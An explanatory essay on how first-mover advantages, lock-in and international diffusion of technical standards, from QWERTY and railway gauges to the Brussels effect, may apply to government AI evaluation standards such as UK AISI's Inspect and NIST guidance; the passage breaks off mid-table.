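# First-mover effects in technical standards and what they imply for AI evaluation

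## What is an AI evaluation standard, and what does it mean to be first with one?

An AI evaluation standard is a published, shared method for testing AI systems. It is meant to give comparable results when different people run the same test on the same system. Since November 2023, several governments have created technical bodies to test the most capable AI models, and some of these bodies have released their methods, software and advice for anyone to use. It is not yet clear whether the first methods released will spread to other countries, become hard to change or be replaced by later ones.

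A government guide or free testing software can be an evaluation standard, even if no official standards organisation has approved it.

### How a test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, offers free testing software called Inspect. The Inspect *Tutorial* includes a small evaluation of a language model's computer security advice. One question asks how to store passwords securely in a database. The target answer is strong hashing algorithms with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt, which mix random characters into a password and then scramble it irreversibly. The model is also instructed to act as a security expert and reply in a few words.

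A correct reply can be worded in many ways, so requiring an exact match with the target would mark some correct answers wrong. Instead, a language model judges whether the reply agrees with the target. The software repeats this for every question, and the score is the share of replies judged correct.

Nearly every step here involves a choice. For instance, Inspect uses the model under test to grade its own answers unless the tester picks a separate grader. The number of attempts matters even more. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a hard question right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. If the tester allows five attempts and counts any success as a pass, the model's chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Testers call this kind of score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Readers can't usefully compare the 30% and 83% figures unless they know the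 rule behind each.

A good score also does not certify that a model is safe. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI's essay on its first year, described the science as too new for independent tests to give that assurance.

### The five parts of an evaluation standard

A country can copy all of another's evaluation standard or only part of it. It can copy five parts separately: vocabulary, protocol, software, test items and thresholds.

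A standard's vocabulary is its set of terms and definitions, and others can adopt the standard's substance without it. For example, NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "performance optimisation" to mean the work of getting a model to show what it can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, openly builds on the NIST draft but calls the same work "capability elicitation".

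A term can also change while its meaning stays the same. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which the order defines using the existing legal definition of the old term. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), noted that it could cause problems if federal wording diverges from existing international standards.

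The protocol is the procedure for prompting, running and scoring the system. It includes the rule about attempts and AISI's rule that testers should not refine their prompts on the tasks they later use for the final score, because that score can overstate what the model can do. A protocol can be just a written document, and a foreign tester can follow it with any software.

Software carries out the protocol. Inspect, a British package, divides an evaluation into a dataset of questions, a "solver" that produces the answers and a "scorer" that marks them, and the user can replace any of these. A ministry abroad could therefore run Inspect with its own questions, language and pass mark, and adopt very little that is British except the software itself. It would probably keep some defaults, though, such as having the model being tested mark its own answers. Moonshot, a Singaporean package, is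 an alternative to Inspect.

Test items are the particular questions or tasks. They become less useful the more widely they circulate, because public items can end up in the data developers use to train new models, and a model that has met the questions before may score higher than it would on fresh ones. The Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk, and NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But nobody can copy a secret test, so a country that wants its private items to count abroad has to persuade other governments to trust its results. Countries usually do this through mutual recognition, an agreement to accept each other's test results without repeating the tests.

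A threshold is a number or level at which a duty begins or a test is passed. The password evaluation has no threshold, so a score of 70% has no consequences until somebody decides what should follow. UK AISI describes capability thresholds as specific abilities that indicate potentially severe risks and should trigger action, and it wants to settle in advance which test results would count as crossing one. Some thresholds don't depend on a test of behaviour. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. Another country could adopt that threshold without using any European tests.

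### Kinds of standard, and who makes them

A formal standard is a document approved by a recognised standards body. A de facto standard is a practice or tool that most people use without such approval. Legal force is a separate matter. Cars in the United States must meet a federal agency's safety standards, whereas AI developers there have shared details of their models by voluntary agreement, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) points out. The NIST draft is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on the draft, observed that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

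Europe's arrangement is somewhere in between. Developers choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but they can use it to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Among other things, signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity (the test supports the tester's conclusion), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can get the same result).

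A voluntary document can also become binding later if legislators cite it in a law or a government buyer writes it into contracts. This could already happen through purchasing in the United States, where the testing center at NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

Formal standards come from a small set of organisations. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) jointly publish worldwide standards for information technology, including AI, and their national members vote on them. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe, and the European Commission can ask them for standards that companies then use to show they comply with EU law. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes standards for communications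 and digital technology, and its direct members include companies. National standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, publish national standards and represent their countries in ISO and IEC. Metrology institutes, such as NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in the UK, maintain units of measurement and calibrate instruments.

### AISI, CAISSI and the Network

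Safety institutes, which are newer than any of these bodies, have published most of the early AI evaluation methods. Here the term means government bodies that test advanced AI models, whatever they are now called, since their names have changed a good deal.

Britain's AISI started work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month, November 2023, and placed it inside NIST. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, as reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. After the order of September 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a name in use by 12 October, the date of Reuters'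 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The same organisation therefore appears under three names in American documents from the past three years.

CAISSI's allocation of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* nonetheless lists among the center's tasks working with NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

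Neither institute can order anyone to use its methods. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a policy brief on the British, American and Japanese bodies, lists the lack of regulatory powers among their common traits. Their methods can spread only if other people find them useful or somebody with legal authority adopts them.

The institutes also work together. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) and the UK became its coordinator,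 as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

### Signs of spread, lock-in and displacement

Spread means the adoption of a standard, or a recognisable part of it, outside the country that wrote it. A foreign rule, guide or test run that contains the standard or that part is evidence of spread, though some of these are stronger evidence than others.

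If a foreign law or official guide names the standard, its drafters knew the work and chose to rely on it, and a law also binds people. But a citation doesn't show that anyone runs the tests. Published results, code or logs from a foreign tester are better evidence of use, although a single trial doesn't show that use is routine.

Resemblance alone is weak evidence that one evaluation guide influenced another. For example, UK AISI separates the tasks for refining prompts from the tasks for final scoring, and another country's guide might well contain the same rule. That would prove almost nothing, because UK AISI describes the separation as standard practice in machine learning, and both countries could have learned it from the same textbooks. Resemblance is stronger evidence when the shared feature is arbitrary, such as an odd cut-off number or the same mistake.

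It also matters which part of a standard spreads, because a laboratory in Seoul can run Inspect, which is British software, without accepting any British view of how dangerous a model may be.

Lock-in means that users stay with a standard because of what they would have to spend or give up to switch, even though they would prefer another if they could all move together. An old standard may simply be good, so evidence of lock-in requires a record of users who acknowledge a better alternative but stay because of what leaving would involve. In AI, lock-in would probably appear in "saturated" tests, on which the leading models all score so high that the test no longer distinguishes them. It would look like lock-in if testers kept reporting such a test mainly because years of earlier scores exist for it, but not if they kept it as an easy check for faults in their software.

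Displacement means that a standard loses its users to a rival or a successor. It shows when people stop running the old standard and new rules and test reports cite the replacement instead. A new label alone doesn't displace a standard. The American order on "Super Intelligence" left previously issued documents as they were, so a tester who followed a NIST guide in August could follow the same procedure in October. A country keeps its lead when its standard is replaced by its own second edition, but loses it when a foreign rival takes the same users.

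The five parts of a standard can last for different lengths of time. The software might stay in use for a decade while testers replace the test items in it every few months.

### Three ways of being first

The first mover is the country or body that publishes a usable evaluation standard before any rival does. A press release that promises a method later doesn't count, but a draft can. For example, NIST took comments on its draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026, and by July the Network was citing that draft in its own guidance.

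Publishing a standard first does not guarantee that it will be adopted first. If one government publishes a careful protocol as a long document in the spring, and another releases working software with a similar protocol built in that autumn, a developer with a model to ship in December may well choose the software. The second government's protocol would then be the first to gain users.

Another way to be first is to supply the draft that a standards committee works from, because everyone else then has to propose changes to it. Participation in ISO and IEC is largely through their national members, and neither AISI nor CAISI is one. Britain's member is the British Standards Institution, and the American member is the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit. A safety institute with years of testing experience could find, when its method reached the committee, that a country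 with much less experience had already submitted a draft.

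## Why might the first standard be hard to replace?

A newcomer can get more value from a widely used standard than from a better one with few users. The first standard to gain users may therefore keep them for a long time. Economists worked out the theory in the 1980s and have disagreed since about how often this happens in practice.

### Typewriters and railway track

The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, named for the first six letters of its top row. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traced the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer. The metal arms that carried the letters on his typewriter jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes reduced the jams by rearranging the letters through trial and error. In 1873 the gun maker Remington acquired the manufacturing rights, and its mechanics finished the layout.

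QWERTY had no great lead at first. The United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs that avoided typebar jams were already appearing. Two rivals, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, first came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

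David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and used the Remington layout from the start. A typewriter was now useful only with a typist who knew its keys, a condition David calls technical interrelatedness. Economies of scale also favored QWERTY, because each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists another reason to learn the layout, and a larger pool of QWERTY typists led more offices to buy the machine. Finally, the typists' investment was nearly irreversible. Retraining them was expensive and rearranging a machine's keys was cheap, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

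QWERTY was the first keyboard to gain a large number of trained users, which is the sense of "first" that matters in the theory, although it was far from the first keyboard invented.

Railway track is a less disputed example. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, describes how the engineer George Stephenson took a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways near Newcastle, where he had worked. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. The gauge has outlasted all the original equipment because railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit the ones already in use. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on past events as well as on present conditions.

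### Arthur's model

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) expresses the argument mathematically. Its model covers any two technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them, and is easy to restate for testing.

Suppose that safety institutes arrive one at a time and each must choose standard A or standard B. Each new arrival is equally likely to favour A or B, and it values its favourite 2 units more than the other. It also gains 0.5 units for every institute that has already adopted the standard it picks, perhaps because it can compare results with them. If *a* institutes have already adopted A and *b* have adopted B, the payoffs are:

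| | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Institute that favours A | 2 + 0.5*a* | 0.5*b* |
| Institute that favours B | 0.5*a* | 2 + 0.5*b* |

An institute that favours B will still choose A if 0.5*a* is greater than 2 + 0.5*b*, which means A leads by more than 4. Institutes that favour A would choose it anyway, so once A leads by 5, every newcomer picks A and the lead can only grow. The same holds for B. In general, for this to happen, the lead has to exceed the strength of the preference divided by the gain per earlier adopter, which here is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4.

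Until then, each arrival raises or lowers the lead by one with equal probability. (At a lead of exactly 4 some institutes face a tie, and this example assumes that they keep to their favourite.) Let P(k) be the chance that A eventually wins when it leads by k. P(k) is the average of P(k + 1) and P(k − 1), so its graph is a straight line. Since P is 0 at a lead of −5 and 1 at a lead of 5, P(k) = (k + 5)/10. A therefore has a 50% chance of winning from an even start and a 70% chance with a head start of two adopters.

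This result depends heavily on how much users gain from one another. If the gain per earlier adopter is 0.1 instead of 0.5, newcomers follow their own preferences until one standard leads by more than 20 adopters, and a head start of two adopters raises A's chance of winning only to about 55%.

The number of institutes matters too, because in a small field an early lead helps a standard but seldom becomes decisive. From an even start, it takes an average of 25 choices for one standard to gain a decisive lead of 5, and the Network has only ten members. If ten institutes choose, one standard gets that far ahead only about 22% of the time. If the first two of the ten pick A, A gains a decisive lead in about 29% of cases and B in fewer than 1%.

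Once a standard has locked in, a modest subsidy to its rival has no effect, as Arthur (1983) explains in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the model. When A leads by 10 in the example above, an institute that favours B is still 3 units better off with A, and the gap widens by 0.5 with each new adopter. A subsidy of 1 unit therefore changes nobody's choice, but one large enough to work could move all the newcomers to B.

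So far neither standard is better for everybody, but Arthur also constructed a case in which everyone loses, with payoffs that Puffert reproduces. Technique A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten earlier adopters. Technique B starts at only 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. Each newcomer can get at least 10 from A and only 4 from B, and so chooses A. After 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 with the same number of users.

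The assumptions are strict: adopters cannot wait, they choose once and never switch, they look only at what earlier adopters did, and nobody owns or promotes either technology. According to the 1989 article, letting adopters anticipate other people's choices can make lock-in worse, because newcomers who expect A to win have a reason to choose it before it leads.

### Waiting for someone else to move

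Even when existing users can switch to a new standard, they may not do so. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, examined how an "installed base" of people already using an old standard affects the adoption of a new one. If the changeover has to be gradual, the first users to switch bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else. This can lead to excess inertia, in which users fail to move to a standard they would be better off sharing.

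Suppose ten institutes all use standard A. Each gains 0.5 units from every other institute on the same standard, and all ten agree that standard B is worth 2 units more in itself. Each institute now gets 4.5 units and would get 6.5 if all ten moved to B. But the first to move would get only 2, and the second and third would also lose at the moment they switched. The fourth and everyone after it would gain immediately. Three willing institutes would be enough to start the change, but each has a reason to let the others go first.

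Farrell and Saloner showed in 1985 that users can switch to a new standard if they all know that the others also prefer it, because the first to switch can count on the rest to follow. When users are unsure of one another's preferences, they can remain on the old standard because each would join a switch already under way, but none is confident enough to start it.

The opposite problem is excess momentum, where a new standard takes over even though existing users lose more than new users gain. New users have nothing invested in the old standard, so they may adopt the new one without considering the harm to existing users, who are left with fewer and fewer partners.

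Farrell and Saloner also found that announcing a product early can decide which standard wins. A government that merely promises a new test suite for next year may persuade other governments to put off choosing one.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

David believed that the typewriter industry had settled on "the wrong system". His evidence included wartime US Navy experiments with a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented. The experiments implied that retraining a typist would pay for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments and the history of rival keyboards, and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative.

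Liebowitz and Margolis retold their investigation of the Navy's keyboard study in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). After a long search, they found a copy of the Navy report at Dvorak International. Fourteen typists had practised on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours, and their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75%. Eighteen typists who trained on QWERTY had improved by only 28%. But the Navy compared the first and last scores for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four scores for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and Earle Strong later reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

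Strong ran his own test for the General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practising Dvorak for four hours a day to regain their old speeds. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. This sample was also small, but Liebowitz and Margolis cite several other studies in which Dvorak's advantage was slight or absent.

This refutes the ten-day claim. How QWERTY won is a separate question, and Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing schools. They did show that QWERTY faced real competition. In 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. But a fast machine is little use to an office that cannot hire anyone trained on it. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that manufacturers could have supplied the training,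 but they did not show that manufacturers did so in the years when QWERTY took over. It is quite possible that QWERTY won because of its early users and that the world lost very little as a result.

Laboratory experiments also give some support to the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for markets that would stay with an inferior product and found none. But their participants did not have decades of habits and equipment to give up, so the experiments are better evidence about how people choose a product than about how they abandon one they have long used.

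### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis then turned from the keyboard to the theory. In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separated three claims that they thought other economists had run together:

- **First-degree path dependence:** an early choice persists and does no harm. If two scoring rules are equally good and one of them happens to catch on, nobody has lost anything.
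- **Second-degree path dependence:** an early choice persists and people come to regret it, but they could not have known better when they made it.
- **Third-degree path dependence:** people make or keep an inferior choice although a better outcome is both known and achievable.

Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that it is rare because somebody can usually profit from fixing it. In Arthur's case where everyone loses, a firm that owned technique B could sell it below cost to the first users and raise the price later. If organising a switch would cost more than the switch is worth, keeping the old standard is efficient, even if it looks poor.

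This is a good argument about efficiency, but it does not rule out lock-in. As Puffert notes, David and Arthur used "lock-in" for outcomes that the people involved cannot remedy, and foresight is worst for new technologies, where early choices matter most. Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme also leaves out who wins. A choice between two equally good standards is harmless in their terms, but it can bring large rewards to the firms that backed the winner, which governments may also care about.

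### The penalties of taking the lead

Lock-in at home can also leave a pioneer with an old version of its own idea while latecomers adopt a better one. David borrowed the phrase "the penalties of taking the lead" from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who complained in 1915 about Britain's undersized railway wagons. The wagons had suited the traffic of their time, but Britain was still using them when American and German traffic had grown and heavier loads called for larger ones.

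In 1988, Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery listed several advantages that latecomers have in business. Latecomers can copy the pioneer's work for less than it originally cost, wait until customers' wants are clearer, and adopt a new technology while the pioneer is still attached to the old one.

*Technology Standards* (Hart, 2009) describes how Japan became the first country with a standard for high-definition television, an analogue system called Hi-Vision. The American film industry at first welcomed it, but the United States chose a digital approach in 1993, and Europe soon abandoned its own analogue standard. Hart judges that Japan stayed with Hi-Vision for too long. No country won the world market, which ended up with three incompatible regional standards. Hi-Vision came first, but it had too few foreign users to protect it when the technology changed.

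### How far a test method resembles a keyboard

Hart distinguishes reference standards, which make measurements agree, from minimum quality standards and compatibility standards, which let devices work together. Keyboards and railway gauges are compatibility standards. An AI evaluation standard combines all three types. Its protocol is closest to a reference standard, its pass mark is a minimum quality standard, and its software has to be compatible with whatever else the tester runs. The theory therefore fits some parts of an evaluation standard better than others.

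The biggest difference is that an institute can use two test methods at once. A railway wagon fits one gauge, and adopters in Arthur's model must pick one technology and keep it. A tester can run an old test and a new one on the same AI model, though this takes extra computing and staff time. A new method can therefore gain users before the old one loses any. If the second test takes little extra work, testers will probably report both scores for a while. Tests that need weeks of expert labour are more like keyboards, because few institutes would have the resources to run two.

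The benefit of each additional user also varies. A shared protocol makes results comparable, but the tenth additional user probably adds less than the first. Arthur found that two technologies can both survive if their increasing returns eventually level off, so several protocols might coexist. Public test items have diminishing returns because they lose value as they leak into training data. Arthur's example of diminishing returns is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. In his model, users of such technologies drift towards whichever option has fewer adopters, and neither option takes over. Public test items are therefore likely to be replaced quickly, unless testers care more about comparing with past scores than about leaks.

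Switching costs can make the first standard hard to replace. Institutes write code around their testing software and train staff to use it. A new scoring method also makes new results hard to compare with earlier ones, though testers can partly fix this by running the new method on older models if those are still available. A threshold in a statute is harder to change because legislators have to amend it. Software and legal thresholds should therefore outlast test items, but finding out whether this is already happening in AI requires looking at the history of particular tests.

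Safety institutes should find it easier to coordinate than typists did, because there are few of them, they know one another, and the Network gives them somewhere to say which method they would prefer. Spulber argues in *Unlocking Technology* that coordination among users removes lock-in. That seems too strong for governments, which may agree that a method is out of date but still bargain over whose should replace it. But it does suggest that simple excess inertia, where everyone wants to switch and nobody knows that the others do too, should be uncommon among institutes that meet regularly. Evaluation standards also have sponsors, unlike the technologies in Arthur's model. A government with a better method could pay for training and conversion tools to help others switch, though it could hardly compete on price with software that is already free.

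Arthur's model also ignores change over time, because it assumes that a technology's value depends only on how many people have adopted it. AI systems change within months, and a method for marking short written answers may be little help in testing a system that works unaided for days. In this respect, AI evaluation is more like television than the typewriter, whose users have needed much the same thing from it for over a century. An institute that introduced the first method would have to keep revising it to keep its users, and each revision would inconvenience more people as the number of users grew.

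## Why would one country's standard be taken up by others?

Governments promote their standards, whereas nobody owns or promotes the technologies in Arthur's model. Political scientists give two main explanations of why one government's standard spreads abroad. One is market size, because foreign companies follow the rules of a country whose market is too large to give up. The other is organisation, because countries that hear about a new international standard early, and agree among themselves what they want from it, get to write much of it. A small country with an early lead can hope to gain much more from organisation than from market size.

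### Wanting one standard, but not the same one

Having several standards for the same thing is expensive, especially when each requires its own tests. American and European road safety regulators used different crash-test dummies, so makers of cars and air bags had to go through at least two sets of tests (Büthe and Mattli, 2010, *Standards for global markets*). A common dummy was agreed in 2004 with both sides taking part, but this did not end the duplication.

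Suppose that Britain and Singapore want to use the same testing software, so that each can easily check the other's results. Britain would rather it were Inspect, and Singapore would rather it were Moonshot. With invented payoffs, the choice looks like this:

| | Singapore uses Inspect | Singapore uses Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Britain uses Inspect | Britain 2, Singapore 1 | Britain 0, Singapore 0 |
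| Britain uses Moonshot | Britain 0, Singapore 0 | Britain 1, Singapore 2 |

Both governments would rather share either standard than use different ones. Once they share one, neither can do better without the other doing worse. Economists call the set of such outcomes the Pareto frontier. In *Global Communications and National Power*, a 1991 study of broadcasting, telephones and satellites, Krasner argued that states disagreed about which point on this frontier to choose, and that their interests and relative power explained the results.

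The dispute can leave both governments worse off than if one had given way. If they choose at the same moment without talking, in one equilibrium each picks its own package two-thirds of the time. Their choices then match only four times in nine, and each government's average payoff is 2/3, compared with the 1 it could have had by accepting the other's package.

A country can get others to adopt its standard by moving first. If Britain has already moved all its testing to Inspect and clearly will not go back, Singapore can only choose between a payoff of 1 for adopting Inspect and 0 for not adopting it, so it adopts Inspect. Britain does not need a larger market or better software for this to happen, but Singapore has to see the decision and believe that it is final.

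The other country also has to care enough about matching. A testing package is useful even to a country that uses it alone. If each country gets a payoff of 1.5 from its own package when the other uses a different one, Singapore will keep Moonshot whatever Britain does, and moving first gains Britain nothing abroad. Household plugs are similar. A common plug would remove a trade barrier, but many countries would eventually have to replace every socket.

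### Hearing early and speaking with one voice

The first product on the market does not always become the formal standard. The original container shipping companies used boxes 24 and 35 feet long. ISO later approved lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, which left those companies with substantial conversion costs, as Bjørkholt (2025) recounts in *The Politics of International Standardization*.

Getting a method into an ISO or IEC standard is valuable partly because of trade law. World Trade Organization rules require members to base technical regulations on international standards whenever possible, so the method can end up in the laws of countries that did not help write the standard.

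*Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) argues that influence in these committees depends on how well a country's own standards institutions fit the international ones, which it calls institutional complementarity. The argument starts from the way ISO and IEC develop a standard, in five formal stages from proposal to approval. Participants decide the standard's scope and basic principles early and its details later, and they cannot reopen a settled point unless a later vote rejects the whole draft. A company that first hears about the standard at the fourth stage, the public enquiry, is therefore mostly left to argue about details.

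A divided country also has trouble getting its standard adopted. ISO and IEC define consensus as the absence of sustained opposition, and opposition counts only if a national member gives a technical reason for it. Each country has one member in each organisation. If its companies want different things, other delegations have little reason to believe that satisfying one company will satisfy the country.

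European institutions suit this system better than American ones. A European country usually has one national standards body, organised in tiers like ISO, and CEN and CENELEC can settle a common European position before international work starts. The United States has several dozen large standards organisations and several hundred specialised ones. They compete, earn much of their revenue by selling their own standards, and tend to share news about international work only with their members. Neither side designed its institutions for this purpose, so Mattli and Büthe regard Europe's advantage as largely accidental.

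### The survey of standards managers

Büthe and Mattli tested the argument with a survey in 2001 and 2002. They questioned standards managers and experts in five industries (chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel) in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK. They received 1,385 responses, a response rate of 32%, though not everyone answered every question.

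| | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more standards to be international | 87% | 95% |
| Think standards *should* be international first and foremost | 52% | 93% |
| Say early involvement is important or very important to influence | 73% | 79% |
| Have heard of a forthcoming standard by the enquiry stage | under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards organisation for help | 3.1% | 16.0% |
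| How often first proposals differ from the firm's own practice (1 = rarely, 5 = very often) | 2.42 | 2.06 |

European firms also took part more in international standards work. Büthe and Mattli compared firms that were similar in exports, switching costs, committee experience and other respects. A European firm was 6.9 percentage points more likely than a comparable American one to be "often" involved, and 11.5 points less likely to be involved rarely or never. Firm size had no effect. Few European or American firms turned to their governments, which counts against the view that state power decides these contests.

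The results fit the theory well, although some of the gaps are small and all of them rely on what managers reported about their own firms. But the survey can't show that organisation matters more than market size. Büthe and Mattli themselves describe the United States and Europe as very evenly matched in economic and political resources, so size could hardly have explained a difference between them.

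Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* (2011) extends the comparison of the same two economies to the body that writes international accounting standards. American institutions were the better fit there, and American interests tended to prevail, as The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* explains. This is stronger evidence because the winner changed with the institutions, but it is not conclusive. Newman and Posner point out in *Putting the EU in Its Place* that the size and liquidity of American financial markets gave US regulators unrivalled power in finance through the 1990s, so market size might explain part of the American success.

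The survey is also old, and governments may take more interest in standards now. Bjørkholt found that political, economic and strategic factors drive work at ISO, and argued that countries can use that work to gain more control over the technologies they depend on.

### Large markets and strict rules

Market power is one explanation, since a company that ignores a large market's rules would lose customers there. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described what became known as the California effect, after the state whose strict car emissions rules spread to other places. Once exporters have paid to comply with a large market's strict rule, they have a reason to lobby for the same rule at home, where competitors that do not export have avoided the cost.

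Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) attributes the spread of standards mainly to the great powers, which in regulation usually means the United States and the European Union. Other countries have good reason to adopt a standard that these powers agree on, but rival standards can persist when the powers disagree.

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, took Vogel's idea from American states to the world. Companies that follow EU rules outside Europe, where no law makes them do so, produce a *de facto* Brussels effect. Foreign governments that pass similar laws produce a *de jure* one. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions for the effect:

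1. The market is so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
2. The government has the expertise and institutions to write and enforce rules.
3. It has the political will to make those rules strict.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave.
5. Companies find it better to use one product or practice everywhere than to make different versions. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

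When Bradford's conditions for a standard to spread hold, she expects the stricter of two equal powers to prevail, whereas Drezner would expect rival standards. Being first is not one of her conditions, so a strict regulator that arrives late could displace a lenient one that came early.

Safety institutes do badly on these conditions because, unlike the EU, they cannot keep a model off the market. The fifth condition is harder to judge for AI testing. If a developer sells the same model in Paris and Seoul, a test for the European authorities also provides some evidence about the Korean product, and repeating it in a weaker form would be pointless. But the developer could add a safeguard only for European users.

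### Did the Brussels effect reach AI?

When the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that parts of it would produce both kinds of Brussels effect. They thought companies were most likely to apply its rules worldwide in products such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers, particularly where a separate non-European version would mean changing the design at an early stage. They thought bans were unlikely to spread this way, because a company can withdraw a banned product from Europe.

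They did give some weight to being first. Their version of regulatory capacity includes writing good rules, ideally before other jurisdictions do, and they thought the EU's early start made its law a plausible blueprint. They expected copying mainly in countries smaller than the United States and China. They also thought copying was plausible in China and in American states such as California, but much less likely at the US federal level.

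Company disclosures suggest, at first sight, that the EU AI Act has influence outside the EU. The Thomson Reuters Foundation collected data on 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the Act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (2026). *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, adds that more of these companies were based in the United States than in any other country.

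However, the Act binds foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so an American company that cites it may only be obeying a law that applies to it. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats this extraterritorial reach as separate from copying by foreign legislatures. The de facto effect that Siegmann and Anderljung forecast would show up as changes to products sold outside Europe, which a count of citations cannot detect. The Brussels Times notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU technology rules by changing only their European services.

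Legislatures have been slower to follow. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed laws resembling the EU's AI Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, though Privacy Laws & Business also discusses Chile as a country copying the Act. Kamath and Teevan (2025) described the Brussels effect as evolving rather than dead, while India, Brazil and Japan developed distinct digital rules.

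On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act and pausing the implementation of parts of it, as Lawfare reported. Such a delay gives other countries a reason to wait too. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) warned that announcing an ambitious framework and then delaying it would damage the EU's credibility, and that other jurisdictions might move ahead in the meantime.

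So the forecast of foreign copying looks too optimistic for now, except in its doubts about Washington. The forecast about companies remains largely untested.

### Coercion, competition, learning and emulation

When a country does adopt a foreign standard, the reason is often hard to establish. In 2006 Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett distinguished four mechanisms by which policies spread between countries. Each should leave somewhat different evidence:

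| Mechanism | Why a government adopts the standard | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | A stronger country or organisation threatens it or offers a reward | Adoption follows the threat or offer, and support weakens once the pressure ends |
| Competition | It fears losing trade or investment to countries that have adopted | Its closest economic rivals adopted first, and its exporters asked for the change |
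| Learning | It has seen the standard work elsewhere | Officials cite results from abroad and leave out the parts that failed |
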